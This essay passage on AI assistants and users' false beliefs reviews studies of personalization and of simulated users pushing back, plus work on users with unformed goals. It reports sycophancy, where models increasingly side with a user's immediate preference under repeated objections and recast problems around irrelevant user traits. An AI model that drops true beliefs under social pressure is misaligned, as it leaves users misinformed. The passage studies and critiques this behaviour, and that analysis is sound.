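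That difference supports the half of the means-end rule about facts. People sometimes notice when they have acted against their own values, but a false belief doesn't feel false to the person who holds it. An assistant that learned only from ratings would therefore get little warning that it was leaving false beliefs uncorrected. The recognition test has the same weakness if the assistant offers the evidence only after a person notices the error herself.

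### What changes when the assistant knows the user

OpenAI's August update to the Model Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Assistants also increasingly remember their users, which might affect how willing they are to challenge them.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models the same prompts with and without a description of the user. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Each description gave randomly drawn details such as the user's age, education, employment and personality. Another model then compared the two answers. If the description had made no difference, the personalized answer would have scored higher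 in half the pairs.

| Prompts | What the judge compared | Pairs in which the personalized answer showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Requests for personal advice | Hedging | 70.0% |
| Requests for personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% |
| Questions from people whom other readers had judged to be at fault | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
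| Questions from people whom other readers had judged to be at fault | Acceptance of the user's framing of the problem | 50.9% |
| Debates | Openness to the user's opinion | 70.4% |

When the prompt included personal information about the user, the models gave advice more warmly but were also more likely to challenge how the user saw their problem. In debates, this information made them more open to the user's opinion, especially if it suggested that the user liked approval. Padding the prompt with neutral text had no such effect, so the cause was the personal information, not the extra length. On a separate set of factual questions, personalization did not systematically make the models give in more.

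The challenges counted in the 26.8% didn't necessarily correct false premises. Kelley and Riedl found that the models often reinterpreted the problem in terms of the user's traits. They had assigned those traits at random, so the traits had no real connection with the question. An assistant that told Dana her trouble finding work came from being an introvert would be challenging her framing, but it might also be giving her a false belief.

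They also built a test that comes closer to the means-end rule. In each of its 250 scenarios, a user has a long-term goal and an immediate preference that conflicts with it. For example, one user wants to exercise without injury but prefers extreme workouts to gradually harder ones. In one experiment, a model defended the long-term goal through ten rounds of objections from a second model playing the user. With each round, the odds that the defender sided with the immediate preference rose by about 42%. Describing the user to the defender made no significant difference. But when the objections also drew on invented personal experience, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with generic objections.

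The same model, Qwen3 235B, played both roles in this experiment, and no real people took part. It is unclear how often the defender broke the means-end rule. Suppose the defender says, "You will probably get injured, but it's your decision, so here is the hard workout." It has given the user the facts and accepted his choice. If it says instead that the hard workout is safe after all, it has abandoned a true belief about means under pressure. The judge recorded only whether each reply fitted the goal or the preference, so it could have marked both replies as the same failure. A better test for this purpose would record the defender's estimate of the injury risk in every round, and count the defender as giving in only if that estimate fell without new evidence.

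### People who haven't decided what they want

The designers of these tests gave every simulated user a goal or an opinion in advance, but real people often start a conversation without one. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that this undermines a common assumption in alignment research, that what a user wants is already fixed and a few clarifying questions would reveal it. Research on how people use computers suggests that they work out much of what they want along the way.

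Suppose Dana had typed, "Write me a plan for changing careers," before she thought of data analysis. An assistant could produce a polished twelve-month plan in seconds, with a target job, a course and a budget. Jo and colleagues describe three things that can go wrong. The assistant may carry out the request before she has formed the goal it depends on (premature execution). She may feel she has made progress even though the plan doesn't serve her in the long run (false satisfaction). The first plan may also anchor her, so that she spends the next month adjusting it and never considers anything very different.

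This is a serious problem for the means-end rule, which leaves u, how much Dana values each outcome, unchanged. In this case, much of u doesn't exist yet. If the assistant fills the gap with a target job and then follows the rule, it will be protecting a goal it supplied itself.

Some of the cases are less troubling for the rule than they look, though. In one, a burnt-out person asks for advice on being more productive. Jo and colleagues say he wants to treat a symptom and may not realize that he is burnt out. But if he thinks a stricter schedule will help when he needs rest, he has a false means-end belief, and the rule covers it. His goal of getting more done may be well formed.

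Where the goal really is unformed, the assistant can still correct beliefs about what each option would involve. It can also show Dana which facts would matter under different goals. Take the two jobs from the discussion of salaries, one rated 8 for pay and 3 for free evenings, the other 5 for pay and 8 for free evenings. Let w be the share of the total weight that she gives to pay, with the rest going to evenings. The first job is better for her when

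8w + 3(1 − w) > 5w + 8(1 − w)

which means that w must be more than 5/8. If she doesn't know her w, the assistant can't say which job is better. But it can tell her that the first one makes sense only if pay matters to her at least 1.7 times as much as her evenings do. If a third job scores 4 for pay and 2 for evenings, the assistant can tell her that it is worse than both of the others whatever weights she chooses, as long as she cares about nothing else. These are facts about her options, and she can use them to work out what she wants without the assistant deciding it for her.

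For a person like this, the rule could reasonably mean that the assistant corrects false beliefs as usual and leaves open whatever she has left open. If it has to assume something to be useful, it should state the assumption and make it easy to change. It also shouldn't treat her first "yes" as a goal, since she may only be reacting to what she saw first. A single plan built around one job would fail this standard, but three short sketches for different priorities would probably meet it.

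Jo and colleagues propose a more ambitious assistant that would identify the kind of task, such as writing or seeking advice, estimate how far the person has got in thinking it through, and respond accordingly. Someone at an early stage would get questions that help them form their own ideas, and someone with a complete outline would get a draft. They support the proposal with illustrative conversations but don't measure whether people end up better off. In those conversations, two existing systems fell short in different ways. CollabLLM tended to deliver finished work too early, and STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions that delayed any help.

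The assistant may misjudge the stage. Dana may need a cover letter within ten minutes to meet a deadline and not want to explore what work means to her. She may also have no settled view about the wording of a birthday poem and not want one. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, either a language model or the developer supplies the stages, so an assistant that insists on them is imposing somebody else's idea of how she should think. This overrides a choice she is entitled to make, though it isn't quite ends paternalism, because it leaves the conclusion to her.

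OpenAI's approach to skills would work here too. The assistant can say in a sentence that the plan depends on what she wants from a career, and offer to talk that through or write a rough version now. If she asks for the rough version, the assistant should mark where it had to guess.
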